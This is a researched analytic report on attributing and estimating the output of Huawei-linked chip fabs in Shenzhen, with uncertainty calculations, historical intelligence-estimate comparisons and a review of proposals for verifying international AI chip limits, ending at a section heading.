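The first official step came on 16 December 2022, before any of the published satellite images, when the United States put PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker run by a former Huawei executive, on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) cites a risk that PXW would divert goods to another listed party, but doesn't name that party. The same document does name Huawei as a possible recipient of goods diverted by the memory maker Yangtze Memory.

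Claims of a wider network followed in August 2023, when Bloomberg reported on a presentation by the US Semiconductor Industry Association. According to Tom's Hardware, the network had five fabs, all for older types of chip. Huawei had bought two of them, from Fujian Jinhua and from Si'En in Qingdao. It was helping to build two in Shenzhen, for PXW and Pensun. The fifth belonged to SwaySure, which would supply Huawei with memory. Tom's Hardware mentions no satellite images and doesn't explain how the association got its information.

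In October 2024 the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against Pensun, SwaySure and Si'En. They argued in their letter that one state fund controlled PXW, Pensun and SwaySure, and that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure. Some of the letter's footnotes are weak because they cite a forum and a question-and-answer site run by the Chinese search company Baidu. One cited post is titled "Is Shengweixu related to Huawei?", using SwaySure's Chinese name.

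Patel and colleagues published satellite images less than two weeks later, in the report that described SMIC's wafer bridge. One image showed Pengjin, a start-up that planned to make gallium nitride chips, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Another showed a new Pensun fab next to one of SMIC's. In each pair, one company was on the Entity List and the other was not. Patel and colleagues concluded that the unlisted companies could import tools for their listed neighbours, but the images are evidence only of where the buildings are.

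The Financial Times's May 2025 report drew on the widest range of evidence. Its reporters compared Planet satellite images of Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, from 2022 and April 2025. They also relied on site visits and people close to the manufacturers, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

| Evidence | Industry association (2023) | SemiAnalysis (2024) | Financial Times (2025) |
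|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None reported | Pengjin is across the street from PXW, and Pensun is next to SMIC | Three plants went up in Guanlan after 2022 |
| Site visits | None reported | None reported | Yes, but the accounts don't separate what they added |
| Company ownership | Huawei bought two fabs; no records cited | A family tree of companies, described as incomplete | State money behind SiCarrier and SwaySure |
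| Unnamed sources | Basis of the claims not explained | None cited | Huawei runs one plant and has close ties to the other two |

The images show that the buildings exist and roughly when they were built. In all three accounts, the link to Huawei comes from other sources.

### The disputed plant in Guanlan

The Financial Times attributed one of the three Guanlan plants to Huawei, one to SwaySure and one to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of a Huawei laboratory. It reported that Huawei's plant would make 7 nm processors for phones and AI.

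Later accounts of the report differ on whether the plant was already running. heise online wrote that Huawei had put the plant into operation. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) reported that construction was nearly finished but full operation was at least a year away, partly because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese tools. Asia Business Daily's *Satellite Images Reveal Change in China... Huawei Moves Toward Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency* described the facilities as still in testing. Most likely, some tools were running but the plant wasn't yet producing in volume.

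The same month, *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, an article by Tsai and Li in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, cited sources who thought that the plant the Financial Times called Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. The article relied mainly on the South Korean outlet The Elec, which had used satellite images to attribute three fabs to SwaySure. One of them reportedly used only Chinese tools, made by SiCarrier.

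The two accounts may describe the same buildings, since both count three plants and include one that depends on Chinese tools. If The Elec meant the Guanlan site, the outlets could agree about the images and still disagree about who occupies the buildings. But Tsai and Li don't say where SwaySure's three fabs are, so this is only a possibility.

Both accounts could also be partly right, because several organisations can have a role in one fab. For example, SwaySure might hold the building and be owned by a state fund, while Huawei's engineers might install a production line there and use its chips. A source who works with the engineers would then call it Huawei's fab, and a source who has seen the lease would call it SwaySure's.

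The Financial Times sent reporters and spoke to people close to the companies, while Tsai and Li relayed other outlets' unnamed sources. Some of Tsai and Li's other figures also contradict each other. The Financial Times's reporting makes the attribution to Huawei somewhat more credible, but not credible enough to count the building as processor capacity.

An environmental filing would best settle the question, because it should name both the applicant and the planned product. A building certificate would name the owner. The US government's entry for SwaySure includes an address at 1 Guiping Road, in the district that contains Guanlan, with no floor or room number. An analyst could check whether that address belongs to the disputed plot.

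Chips could eventually provide evidence too. The Huawei phone processor that TechInsights took apart in December 2025 came from SMIC, according to Bloomberg Government. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) still described SMIC as the manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei therefore still depended on SMIC, but this is weak evidence against a Huawei line in Guanlan, because volume production there may not have started. If the structures were complete in April 2025 and the plant took as long as TSMC's first Phoenix fab, volume production would begin between February 2027 and April 2028.

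### How ownership, staff and buildings can mislead

Company registries give the clearest information about ownership, but they don't lead to Huawei. Tsai and Li report that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-owned fund, wholly owns PXW, Pensun, SwaySure and Pengjin. According to EqualOcean, SwaySure was set up in March 2022 with registered capital of 5 billion yuan, all of it controlled by the city.

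A shared owner is good evidence that the four companies are connected to one another. It is much weaker evidence that Huawei runs them, because a city that wanted a chip industry might fund several chipmakers whether or not Huawei was involved. Hefei backed CXMT in a similar way. The ownership argument is weaker still for Si'En and for DGGMT, a company in neighbouring Dongguan, because those two are accountable to their own city governments.

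Tsai and Li also cite a Bloomberg report that both Huawei and the Shenzhen fund had invested in PXW, Pensun and SwaySure. That is hard to reconcile with the fund owning each company outright. Huawei may have sold its shares, or it may have provided money, equipment or orders without taking shares. A current registry entry would show neither, but dated copies of earlier entries could at least show whether Huawei had ever been a shareholder.

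Office addresses also link Pensun and SwaySure. The US government lists both on floors 54 to 56 of a building on Mintang Road in Shenzhen. Unrelated chipmakers would be unlikely to share three whole floors, so this supports common management, although the fund could have rented the offices for both.

A company's office address also doesn't show where it makes wafers. Pensun's entry lists the Mintang Road floors, a room in another office building, and 3001 Jinxiu West Road. The last has no floor or room number, so it is the most likely of the three to be the fab.

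Former Huawei employees reportedly run PXW and SwaySure. This fits the claim that Huawei controls them, but any new chip company in Shenzhen would want to hire people from Huawei, which is based there. Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, once led SwaySure, and a co-founder of SMIC founded Si'En, but nobody concludes from this that Elpida or SMIC controls those companies.

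Staff who work for Huawei and one of the chipmakers at the same time would be much stronger evidence. The Financial Times reported that Huawei shared personnel and technology with SwaySure and SiCarrier. Tsai and Li quote an industry insider who said that even factory employees talked of Huawei operating the plants. Employees may well know who gives them instructions, but the insider's account is secondhand.

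The buildings' appearance can also suggest a connection. TrendForce's summary describes the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants as distinctively designed. If they resemble each other or Huawei's own sites, they may share an architect, a contractor or a client. A common landlord could explain the resemblance equally well, since the city could have commissioned all the buildings. Fabs can also look alike because one was copied from another, as HSMC reportedly did in Wuhan with an older TSMC or SMIC plant, though neither company was involved in the Wuhan fab.

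Proximity is the weakest evidence of who controls a fab. Chip companies often share industrial parks because they need the same power, water and waste treatment. Pensun, for example, is on the same street as SMIC but is not part of it.

These clues are not independent, because the city's decision to support a group of chipmakers would by itself produce a common shareholder, shared offices, similar buildings and neighbouring sites. Together, the four clues should count for little more than one. Evidence that the city's involvement can't explain, such as a patent filed jointly with Huawei or a Huawei order for tools to be delivered to a SwaySure address, would add much more.

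### The Entity List and Huawei's denials

The United States listed most of the remaining companies on 2 December 2024, five weeks after SemiAnalysis published its images.

| Company | Added to the Entity List | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | 30 October 2018; stricter rules from December 2024 | Its growing memory capacity, among other reasons |
| PXW | 16 December 2022; stricter rules from December 2024 | Risk of diversion to an unnamed listed party |
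| Pensun | 2 December 2024 | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts |
| SwaySure | 2 December 2024 | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts |
| Si'En | 2 December 2024 | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts |
| SiCarrier | 2 December 2024 | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts |
| Pengjin | Not in the 2022 or 2024 additions | – |
| DGGMT | Not in the 2022 or 2024 additions | – |

TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* calls the listings the closest thing to official confirmation that the companies form one network. The listings matter because the government may have intelligence it hasn't published. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) finds only that the companies pose a "significant risk" of helping Huawei towards Chinese production of advanced chips, which could also be true of an independent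 supplier. It doesn't state that Huawei owns or runs the fabs. SiCarrier's entry links it to Huawei more directly by listing a Huawei alias.

The listings also don't show that foreign tools stopped arriving. Officials normally refuse licences to supply Pensun and SwaySure with a specified set of advanced tools, but they decide case by case on other items. An analyst who assumed that neither company could import anything after 2024 might underestimate their capacity.

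Pengjin's reported owner is the Shenzhen fund, which was not among the 2024 additions. Unless the government lists the fund or Pengjin itself, even a revived Affiliates Rule wouldn't cover Pengjin, however closely it worked with Huawei, because the rule is based on ownership.

Huawei did not immediately respond to Reuters when the network claims appeared in August 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Huawei has since denied any connection with SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to Asia Business Daily's account of the Financial Times article. In July 2026 TechRadar wrote that Huawei also denied that a network of 11 fabs exists.

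The denials are weak evidence either way. Huawei would deny the claims if they were false, but it would also have reason to if they were true, because unlisted partners could lose access to foreign tools if it admitted them. The wording of a denial also matters, because a company can truthfully deny operating a fab even if it helped design the fab, its former engineers work there, and the fab is reserved for its chips.

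### Checking the count of 11 fabs

The figure of 11 fabs comes from The Elec's reporting in 2025. Tsai and Li's account of that reporting names seven companies, but their fab counts for those companies don't add up to 11.

| Company | Number of fabs given | Minimum implied by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Si'En | 5 | 5 |
| PXW | 2 | 2 |
| Pensun | 2 | 2 |
| SwaySure | 3 | 1 |
| Fujian Jinhua | No number, but "active" lines | 1 |
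| DGGMT | No number, but a site said to work below 7 nm | 1 |
| Pengjin | No number | 0 |
| Total | At least 12 | 12 |

The minimum counts SwaySure's three buildings as one fab, because they may be one. If they are three fabs, the total is at least 14. Tsai and Li also count nine fabs in a group that appears to include SwaySure and DGGMT, but Si'En, PXW and Pensun account for all nine, which would leave none for SwaySure and DGGMT.

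Different definitions of a fab may explain some of this. The 2023 presentation credited Si'En with one fab, and Tsai and Li credit it with five. Si'En could have built four more, but more likely someone counted separate buildings, production lines or planned phases as fabs. Different names for one company can also cause double counting. Pensun has appeared as Pengxinxu, PXX and PST, so an analyst merging lists from different years could easily enter it twice.

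The claim that at least five of the fabs can work below 7 nm is harder to believe. Zuhair, in *Huawei Strengthens Its Grip Over The Chip Supply Chain*, took the same report by The Elec to mean that five fabs could make 7 nm chips. That would match SMIC's known technology, whereas working below 7 nm would put several companies with no known advanced products ahead of SMIC, China's most experienced chipmaker.

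Earlier descriptions of the companies don't support either version very well.

| Company | 2023 presentation | Later descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| PXW | Image sensors and radio chips | Advanced processors (SemiAnalysis); older processors (Financial Times) |
| Pensun | Processors at 28 and 40 nm | Phone chips (Tsai and Li) |
| SwaySure | Memory for cars and consumer devices | Memory (all accounts) |
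| Si'En | Controllers at 28 to 180 nm, and power chips | Power chips (Financial Times); chips for connected devices (Tsai and Li) |

SwaySure's place among the five is especially odd because a "7 nm" label means little for DRAM, whose generations chipmakers measure differently from those of processors. Si'En's reported products don't need 7 nm technology either. "Capable of" may mean that a company hopes to reach 7 nm, or that its cleanroom is suitable for the tools. Neither meaning would justify counting five advanced fabs in an estimate of China's current output.

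Spending on tools is a better measure of wafer capacity than the number of fabs, which is a poor one. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network would buy $7.3 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, up 27% from the year before. CXMT's machinery had cost 203 billion yuan, or about $28 billion, by mid-2025. If the network got as much capacity for its money as CXMT did, its 2024 purchases would be enough for roughly 50,000 to 76,000 wafers a month.

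That is only an indication of scale. It uses the wide range for CXMT's capacity derived from the company's electricity purchases, and processors may need more equipment per wafer than memory. Some of the tools may also still be in storage. The spending estimate depends on which companies Patel and colleagues included. If Huawei doesn't control Si'En or Pengjin, their tools shouldn't count toward Huawei's total.

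### The reported DRAM plant

In July 2026 several outlets reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese authorities were building a memory fab in Shenzhen. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gave a target of 140,000 wafers a month, starting at 28 nm. Li's *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (2026) attributed the project to memory shortages and export controls.

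The story has less support than the number of articles suggests. tbreak traced the details to a single X account. The technology site Wccftech had repeated them and rated the story "plausible", with 55% confidence. it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* noted that there was no independent confirmation.

Much of the story may also be old. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes the technology site XDA as saying that the 140,000 figure was not new and that public records indicated SwaySure's production line was already operating. According to tbreak, the post on X also claimed that a former TSMC director had become chief executive and a former Elpida executive had joined as a strategist. The 2024 congressional letter cites a June 2022 article whose headline mentions a former TSMC plant manager, Elpida's president and SwaySure's plan for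 a 12-inch DRAM fab. Sakamoto, the former Elpida president whom SwaySure hired in 2022, had died by May 2025. The 2026 report looks like a new version of the original plan, though it could concern another Elpida executive and a second plant.

The headline in the letter's footnote puts trial production in early 2024. If that date is accurate, the first plant was due to start trials well before the Financial Times described the Guanlan site as unfinished. SwaySure may have had an earlier line elsewhere, or the project may have been late.

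The plant's technology also doesn't quite fit press commentary linking it to Huawei's need for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI accelerators use. A plant starting at 28 nm would be well behind CXMT, whose DRAM was already at about 18 nm in 2022. SwaySure might begin with older memory and upgrade later, as CXMT did, but its early output would probably be of little use for AI accelerators.

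Satellite images could test whether the target of 140,000 wafers a month is physically plausible. That is about two and a half times the planned output of one of Micron's New York fabs, and more than half of the 265,000 wafers a month that it-daily gives for CXMT. Other memory fabs have an estimated 0.6 to 1.0 square metres of cleanroom per monthly wafer, so the plant would need 84,000 to 140,000 square metres. If SwaySure's buildings in Guanlan had much less floor space than that, the target would have to include later phases or another site.

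SwaySure's founding in 2022, state ownership and place on the Entity List are documented. Satellite images confirm that there are new plants in Guanlan, and almost all accounts attribute one of them to the company. XDA's reference to public records suggests that SwaySure has a working line, but does not indicate how many wafers it can process. Huawei's role, the 140,000-wafer figure and the existence of a second plant were unconfirmed in July 2026. An estimate of current output should therefore treat the 140,000 wafers as a reported plan and SwaySure's installed capacity as unknown.

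## How far the signals together narrow an output estimate

Outsiders can see the building at the disputed plant in Shenzhen but don't agree on who runs it or what it makes. At other plants, analysts got closer to estimating output, though usually later and with the owner's help.

| Case | Furthest link the evidence reached | How early | Match with disclosed figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | Images: shell. Announcements: tool move-in and start of production | Permit applications three months before groundwork; finished shell about two years before planned production | A forecast from the shell includes the current production target, but also part of 2028 |
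| Wuhan, Jinjiang and Taylor | Court records and suppliers' statements: whether tools would arrive | In Wuhan, one to three months before work stopped | Plans of 30,000 and 60,000 wafers a month became zero in Wuhan and 5,000 in Jinjiang |
| Micron, New York | Impact statement: cleanroom area and planned capacity | Four to five years before planned production | Roof area alone gives 33,000–171,000 wafers a month per fab, against a planned 56,000 |
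| TSMC, Taiwan | Electricity: installed capacity. Process-gas emissions: output | After the end of each year | Electricity overstated 2023 output by 40%; emissions matched it |
| CXMT, Hefei | Land records: new sites. Prospectus: utilisation | Land records up to five years before the lines were due to be ready | Electricity overstated the 2024 wafer count by 19% when scaled from 2022 |
| SMIC | Company reports: total capacity and utilisation. Teardowns: process node | Every quarter for the totals; after a phone goes on sale for the node | SMIC discloses no advanced-node capacity to compare with |
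| Huawei-linked fabs, Shenzhen | Images: shells. Registries: owners | Images after the buildings went up | No disclosed figures |

Land records, permits and images gave years of warning, but only about buildings. Almost all information about utilisation and output came from the companies, usually afterwards. Even the emissions figures that closely tracked TSMC's output came from its own sustainability report.

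Company schedules often fill the gaps between images, and TSMC's first Phoenix fab gives some idea of how reliable they are. Construction began in April 2021 with production planned for early 2024, according to TweakTown's *TSMC's semiconductor foundry in the United States will begin trial production*. TSMC then moved the target to 2025 because of labour problems, as Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reported. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, about three quarters after the first target and slightly before the revised one.

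Workers raised the second fab's last steel beam on 22 February 2024, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC Arizona achieves 'topping' milestone on second fab* (2024), so the shell was visible at least 40 months before volume production is due. ABC15's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule* reports that Wei described construction as complete on 17 April 2025, three months before the July announcement that TrendForce cited. If it was complete by then, the minimum time from finished structure to volume production at this fab rises from 23 to 26 months.

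Phoenix also provides a check on estimating capacity from electricity. In December 2022 TSMC said that its first two fabs there would make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* gives an estimate of 20,000 for the first fab. At TSMC's company-wide average electricity use per wafer, the electricity that NIST expects each fab to use would be enough for 45,000 wafers a month, 1.8 times TSMC's figure. TSMC's plans have changed since 2022, so the two numbers may not describe quite the same fabs. But an analyst who has to use an average from other plants could realistically make an error of this size.

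### An estimate for an invented fab

Suppose an environmental filing gives the cleanroom area of a Chinese logic fab as 30,000 square metres, and an analyst wants to know how many advanced wafers it starts each month:

advanced wafer starts = cleanroom area × wafer starts per square metre × share of tools installed × utilisation × share at the advanced node

"Share of tools installed" here means installed capacity divided by planned capacity. The inputs below are illustrative, but most of the ranges have some basis in the cases.

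| Input | Central value | Error factor | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly wafer starts per square metre | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.47–1.36 | Estimates for four fabs run from 0.6 to 1.7, with logic fabs at the lower end |
| Share of tools installed | 70% | 1.3 | 54–91% | 50–70% in NIST's half-equipped case; 79% and 91% for CXMT's newer lines |
| Utilisation | 80% | 1.2 | 67–96% | 65–75% at TSMC in 2023; about 95% at CXMT in 2025 |
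| Share at the advanced node | 40% | 2 | 20–80% | Invented; none of the cases gives this share for a single fab |

The central values give a planned capacity of 24,000 wafers a month, of which 16,800 is installed. At 80% utilisation the fab starts about 13,400 wafers a month, and about 5,400 of them are advanced.

An error factor of 1.7 means that the true value probably lies between the central value divided by 1.7 and the central value multiplied by 1.7. "Probably" has to mean the same thing for every input, for example a 90% chance. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, the squares of the logarithmic errors add up too:

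combined factor = exp(√Σ(ln fᵢ)²)

For the four factors, the sum of squares is 0.28 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.48 = 0.86. Its square root is 0.93, and exp(0.93) is about 2.5. The fab therefore starts between 2,100 and 13,600 advanced wafers a month.

The combined factor is 2.5, not the 5.3 that comes from multiplying the four factors together, because independent errors partly cancel. The higher figure would be right only if all four inputs were off by their full amount in the same direction.

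The share at the advanced node accounts for 56% of the sum of squares, wafer starts per square metre for 33%, the share of tools installed for 8% and utilisation for 4%. Knowing the exact node share would reduce the combined factor from 2.5 to 1.9, but knowing the exact utilisation would hardly change it.

A better measurement of the building would not help much either, because the other errors are much larger. If there were no filing and the analyst knew only that the cleanroom covered 50–92% of the roof area, the combined factor would rise only to 2.7.

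This method doesn't work for a fab that may have no advanced line, because dividing 5,400 by any factor never gives zero. For the disputed plant in Guanlan, an analyst should first state the chance that it makes no advanced chips, then give an output range that assumes it does make them.

Using 5,400 for every fab would also make a total across many fabs too low. The range extends further above 5,400 than below it, so the average of the possible values is higher than the central one. If 2,100–13,600 is a 90% range and the logarithms of the possible values follow a bell curve, the average is about 6,300.

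### Adding one piece of evidence at a time

Now suppose the analyst obtains a power record, a set of tool tenders and a utilisation figure from the company. For simplicity, each agrees with the central estimate, so only the width of the range changes.

The power record gives a second estimate of installed capacity. Phoenix and TSMC's company average suggest that electricity use per wafer could be anywhere from 1,920 to 5,100 kWh, an error factor of about 1.6 around the middle. The estimate from floor area and installed tools has a factor of 1.8. Two independent estimates of the same quantity combine like this:

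1 ÷ (ln f)² = 1 ÷ (ln f₁)² + 1 ÷ (ln f₂)²

The combined estimate of installed capacity has an uncertainty factor of 1.4. A power draw of about 72 megawatts would match the central estimate of 16,800 wafers a month. If the meter showed half that draw, the estimate would fall to about 11,000 rather than 8,400, because the floor area still counts as evidence.

The tenders list etching, deposition and lithography tools. Many etching and deposition tools for each lithography machine would suggest the repeated exposures used at 7 nm. We assume that knowing this ratio cuts the error factor for the node share from 2 to 1.5, but this is a guess because the cases include no disclosed node share to test it against.

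The company's utilisation figure cuts that error factor from 1.2 to 1.08. Some error remains because even published figures can differ from sales, by about 8% at SMIC.

| Evidence | Combined factor if this is the only addition | Combined factor with all evidence so far | Advanced wafers a month with all evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 2.53 | 2,100–13,600 |
| Power record | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2,400–12,000 |
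| Tool tenders | 2.10 | 1.78 | 3,000–9,600 |
| Utilisation figure | 2.50 | 1.74 | 3,100–9,300 |

The tenders help most because they address the most uncertain input. The utilisation figure, which outsiders can hardly get without the company's help, adds almost nothing. It would be more useful to an analyst following one fab from year to year, because most of the error in wafer starts per square metre would then cancel out.

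Even with all three pieces of evidence, the top of the range is three times the bottom. An analyst could tell this fab from one starting 30,000 advanced wafers a month, but not from one starting 8,000.

### When several sources count as one

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but errors often aren't. In 1955 the Soviet Union appears to have flown the same ten bombers past a reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, which made the repeat passes look like new evidence. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this gave the impression of at least 20 bombers in service. Analysts who allowed for aircraft that were out of action could then assume a total of up to 40.

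News about fabs can mislead in the same way. NIST, ABC15 and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* all gave 2028 as TSMC's planned or original date for production at the second Phoenix fab, because the date came from TSMC. When Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027, as Focus Taiwan reported, the old date became wrong wherever it had been repeated. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* also gives 2027 but adds no independent support for the new date.

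The effect of this kind of repetition can be calculated. Suppose *n* sources each have an error factor *f*, and the correlation between their logarithmic errors is *ρ*, which is 0 for independent sources and 1 for copies. The error factor of their average is:

combined factor = f^√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Four reports, each with an error factor of 2, have a combined error factor of 1.4 if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2 if all four repeat one announcement. The articles about the 140,000-wafer memory plant in Shenzhen are close to the last case, since most of their details come from one account on X.

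An analyst can check for this by tracing each figure, including those in commercial databases, to whoever first measured or announced it, and counting those original sources instead of the articles.

Different kinds of measurement can share an error too. If the invented fab makes more complex chips than the analyst assumed, each wafer will need more floor area and more electricity, so the analyst will overestimate output from both the area and the power record. If their errors were completely shared, the power record would reduce the combined factor only to about 2.4 instead of 2.2.

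Shared weaknesses also matter when analysts search for unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting a hidden data centre. For example, if two methods each find 70% of sites and their failures are unrelated, together they find 91%. But both may miss the same sites. One satellite image classifier they describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so searching public records would help least with the sites the classifier misses.

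### How well combined estimates have worked

No published study seems to have tested a combined estimate of a fab's wafer output against its actual output. The closest example is Epoch AI's work on data centres, which combines satellite images, permits and company statements.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That almost exactly matches the water flow in a permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but its estimates were 77–118% of the reference values it could find. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Some of this accuracy comes from adjusting the model to fit the same reference values, so a new set of sites would be a fairer test.

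Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, for each building at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. It chose 147, which it considered the most trustworthy and consistent with the rest, instead of averaging them. Choosing one estimate makes sense if some sources are much better than others or depend on one another, but the result then relies on the analyst's judgement.

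Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error than the formulas allow for. Epoch AI once used its cooling-tower model on a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Fab analysts could make a similar mistake with a utility building.

Comparing similar equipment at one site can work well. The local utility in Memphis had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation at xAI's Colossus data centre. The Federation of American Scientists explains that an analyst could infer about the same capacity for a third substation of similar size, and the utility's later statements supported that estimate.

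An analyst without a meter reading could use Epoch AI's method to estimate the invented fab's power from its cooling equipment. If the error were as small as Epoch AI expects for data centres, the combined factor would be 2.3, compared with 2.2 for a metered record. The error would probably be larger for a fab.

Two published estimates of AI chips reaching China are useful for comparing the width of the range, but not the wafer numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ends of that range differ from the central estimate by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, which makes it almost as wide as the starting range for the invented fab. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000,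 with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. This range is much narrower, and most of the uncertainty comes from a single input, sales of Nvidia's A100 chip.

### Why a building shows the maximum better than the actual level

If the analyst knows only the invented fab's cleanroom area, the upper value of 1.36 wafer starts per square metre implies that the fab could start at most 41,000 wafers a month. The other inputs are shares that cannot exceed 100%, so missing tools, idle capacity and older chips can only lower the number of advanced wafers. The area gives no minimum above zero, and its maximum is more than seven times the central estimate of 5,400.

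Two scientists advising the American government during the Cold War, Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner, faced a similar problem when they tried to estimate how many rockets the Soviet Union could build each year from its factory floor space. According to We Are The Mighty, they did not know how much of the space was for rockets, whether the factories had enough materials or how efficient they were. They prepared a worst-case number for the president, which can be useful as an upper limit but is a poor forecast.

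Official estimates from those years were often far too high. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They also projected 700–800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that served as tankers. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, blames the missile error mainly on missing information and on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. Some estimates were too low, including those for the number of medium bombers in the mid-1950s.

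New evidence showed that estimates of the Soviet bomber force had been too high and their ranges too narrow. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House memo, compares two successive forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959. The 1957 forecast was 250–450, and the 1958 forecast was 100–150, entirely below the earlier range. An analyst who estimates a fab's output with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 2.5 could be wrong in the same way if a basic assumption, such as that the building has an advanced line, is false.

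Garthoff credits U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories with helping to correct the inflated Cold War bomber estimates, and satellite photographs in 1961 with helping to do the same for missiles. Bombers and missiles spend time outdoors, where analysts can count them in photographs. Wafers stay inside the cleanroom until they leave in sealed containers, so better images of a fab would not correct an output estimate in the same way.

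Evidence of particular deliveries has the opposite weakness, because it gives only a minimum. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* noted in 1957 that figures based on observed deliveries "should be considered as minimums". The same applies to a fab whose tool deliveries are only partly known. Demand for a single product is also a poor guide to total capacity. In their baseline scenario, Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, less than half of their estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

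Some apparent maximums are not physical limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus by April 2025, although xAI's permits were for 15. A roof is a firmer limit than a permit because the owner can't exceed it without building something visible. But the owner can still raise a fab's maximum output under the same roof by installing faster tools or turning support space into cleanroom.

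## Proposals to verify limits on chip production by watching fabs

Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on states knowing how many advanced chips other states make. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, so a state could check compliance with a limit on training by accounting for the chips. This works only if no fab is secretly supplying more.

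Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals from 2024 and 2025. Six would track chip production, three would send inspectors to fabs, and two would cap the number of chips made. Neither proposal with a cap lists fab inspections, although tracking production could involve inspectors too.

### What satellites and inspectors would each do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state needs another government's permission to inspect its fabs, but not to watch them by satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also estimates how soon each method it covers could be ready, and suggests that satellite searches for new fabs could start within a year.

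Two longer reports from July 2025 give satellites a smaller role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. It leaves satellite images and open-source information out of the six because a determined state could get around them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) would use satellites to detect sites that states have not declared, but not as the only means of checking compliance.

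*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

| Proposal | Role of satellite images | Checks at the fab or afterwards |
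|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Detect unauthorised data centres and chip manufacturing | Inspectors establish how many chips a fab makes, and of what kind |
| Scher and Thiergart | Detect unregistered fabs, together with human sources | A register of plants, custody records, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits |
| Baker and colleagues | Help to find fabs and data centres | Random checks of chips' locations and owners, from manufacture to destruction |
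| Harack and colleagues | Help to show whether declarations are complete | Checks that chips match their expected design |
| Scher and colleagues | Help to find data centres with existing chips | Tracking of newly made AI chips |

None of the five proposals relies on satellites to measure a fab's output. Satellites would locate the fab, and inspectors or records would provide the count. Finding every fab matters a great deal for some of the other methods. For example, Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received confirmation that their owner was complying. States would first have to locate all the fabs, because a secret one could make chips without this feature.

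The proposals give little detail on how to recognise a fab from above. Wasil and colleagues list appearance and heat as signs of chip manufacturing, but their explanation covers only data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling equipment may distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings. Fabs have large cooling systems too, so an analyst would also have to look for gas yards and ultrapure water plants, which a data centre doesn't need.

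### The case for checking chips where they are made

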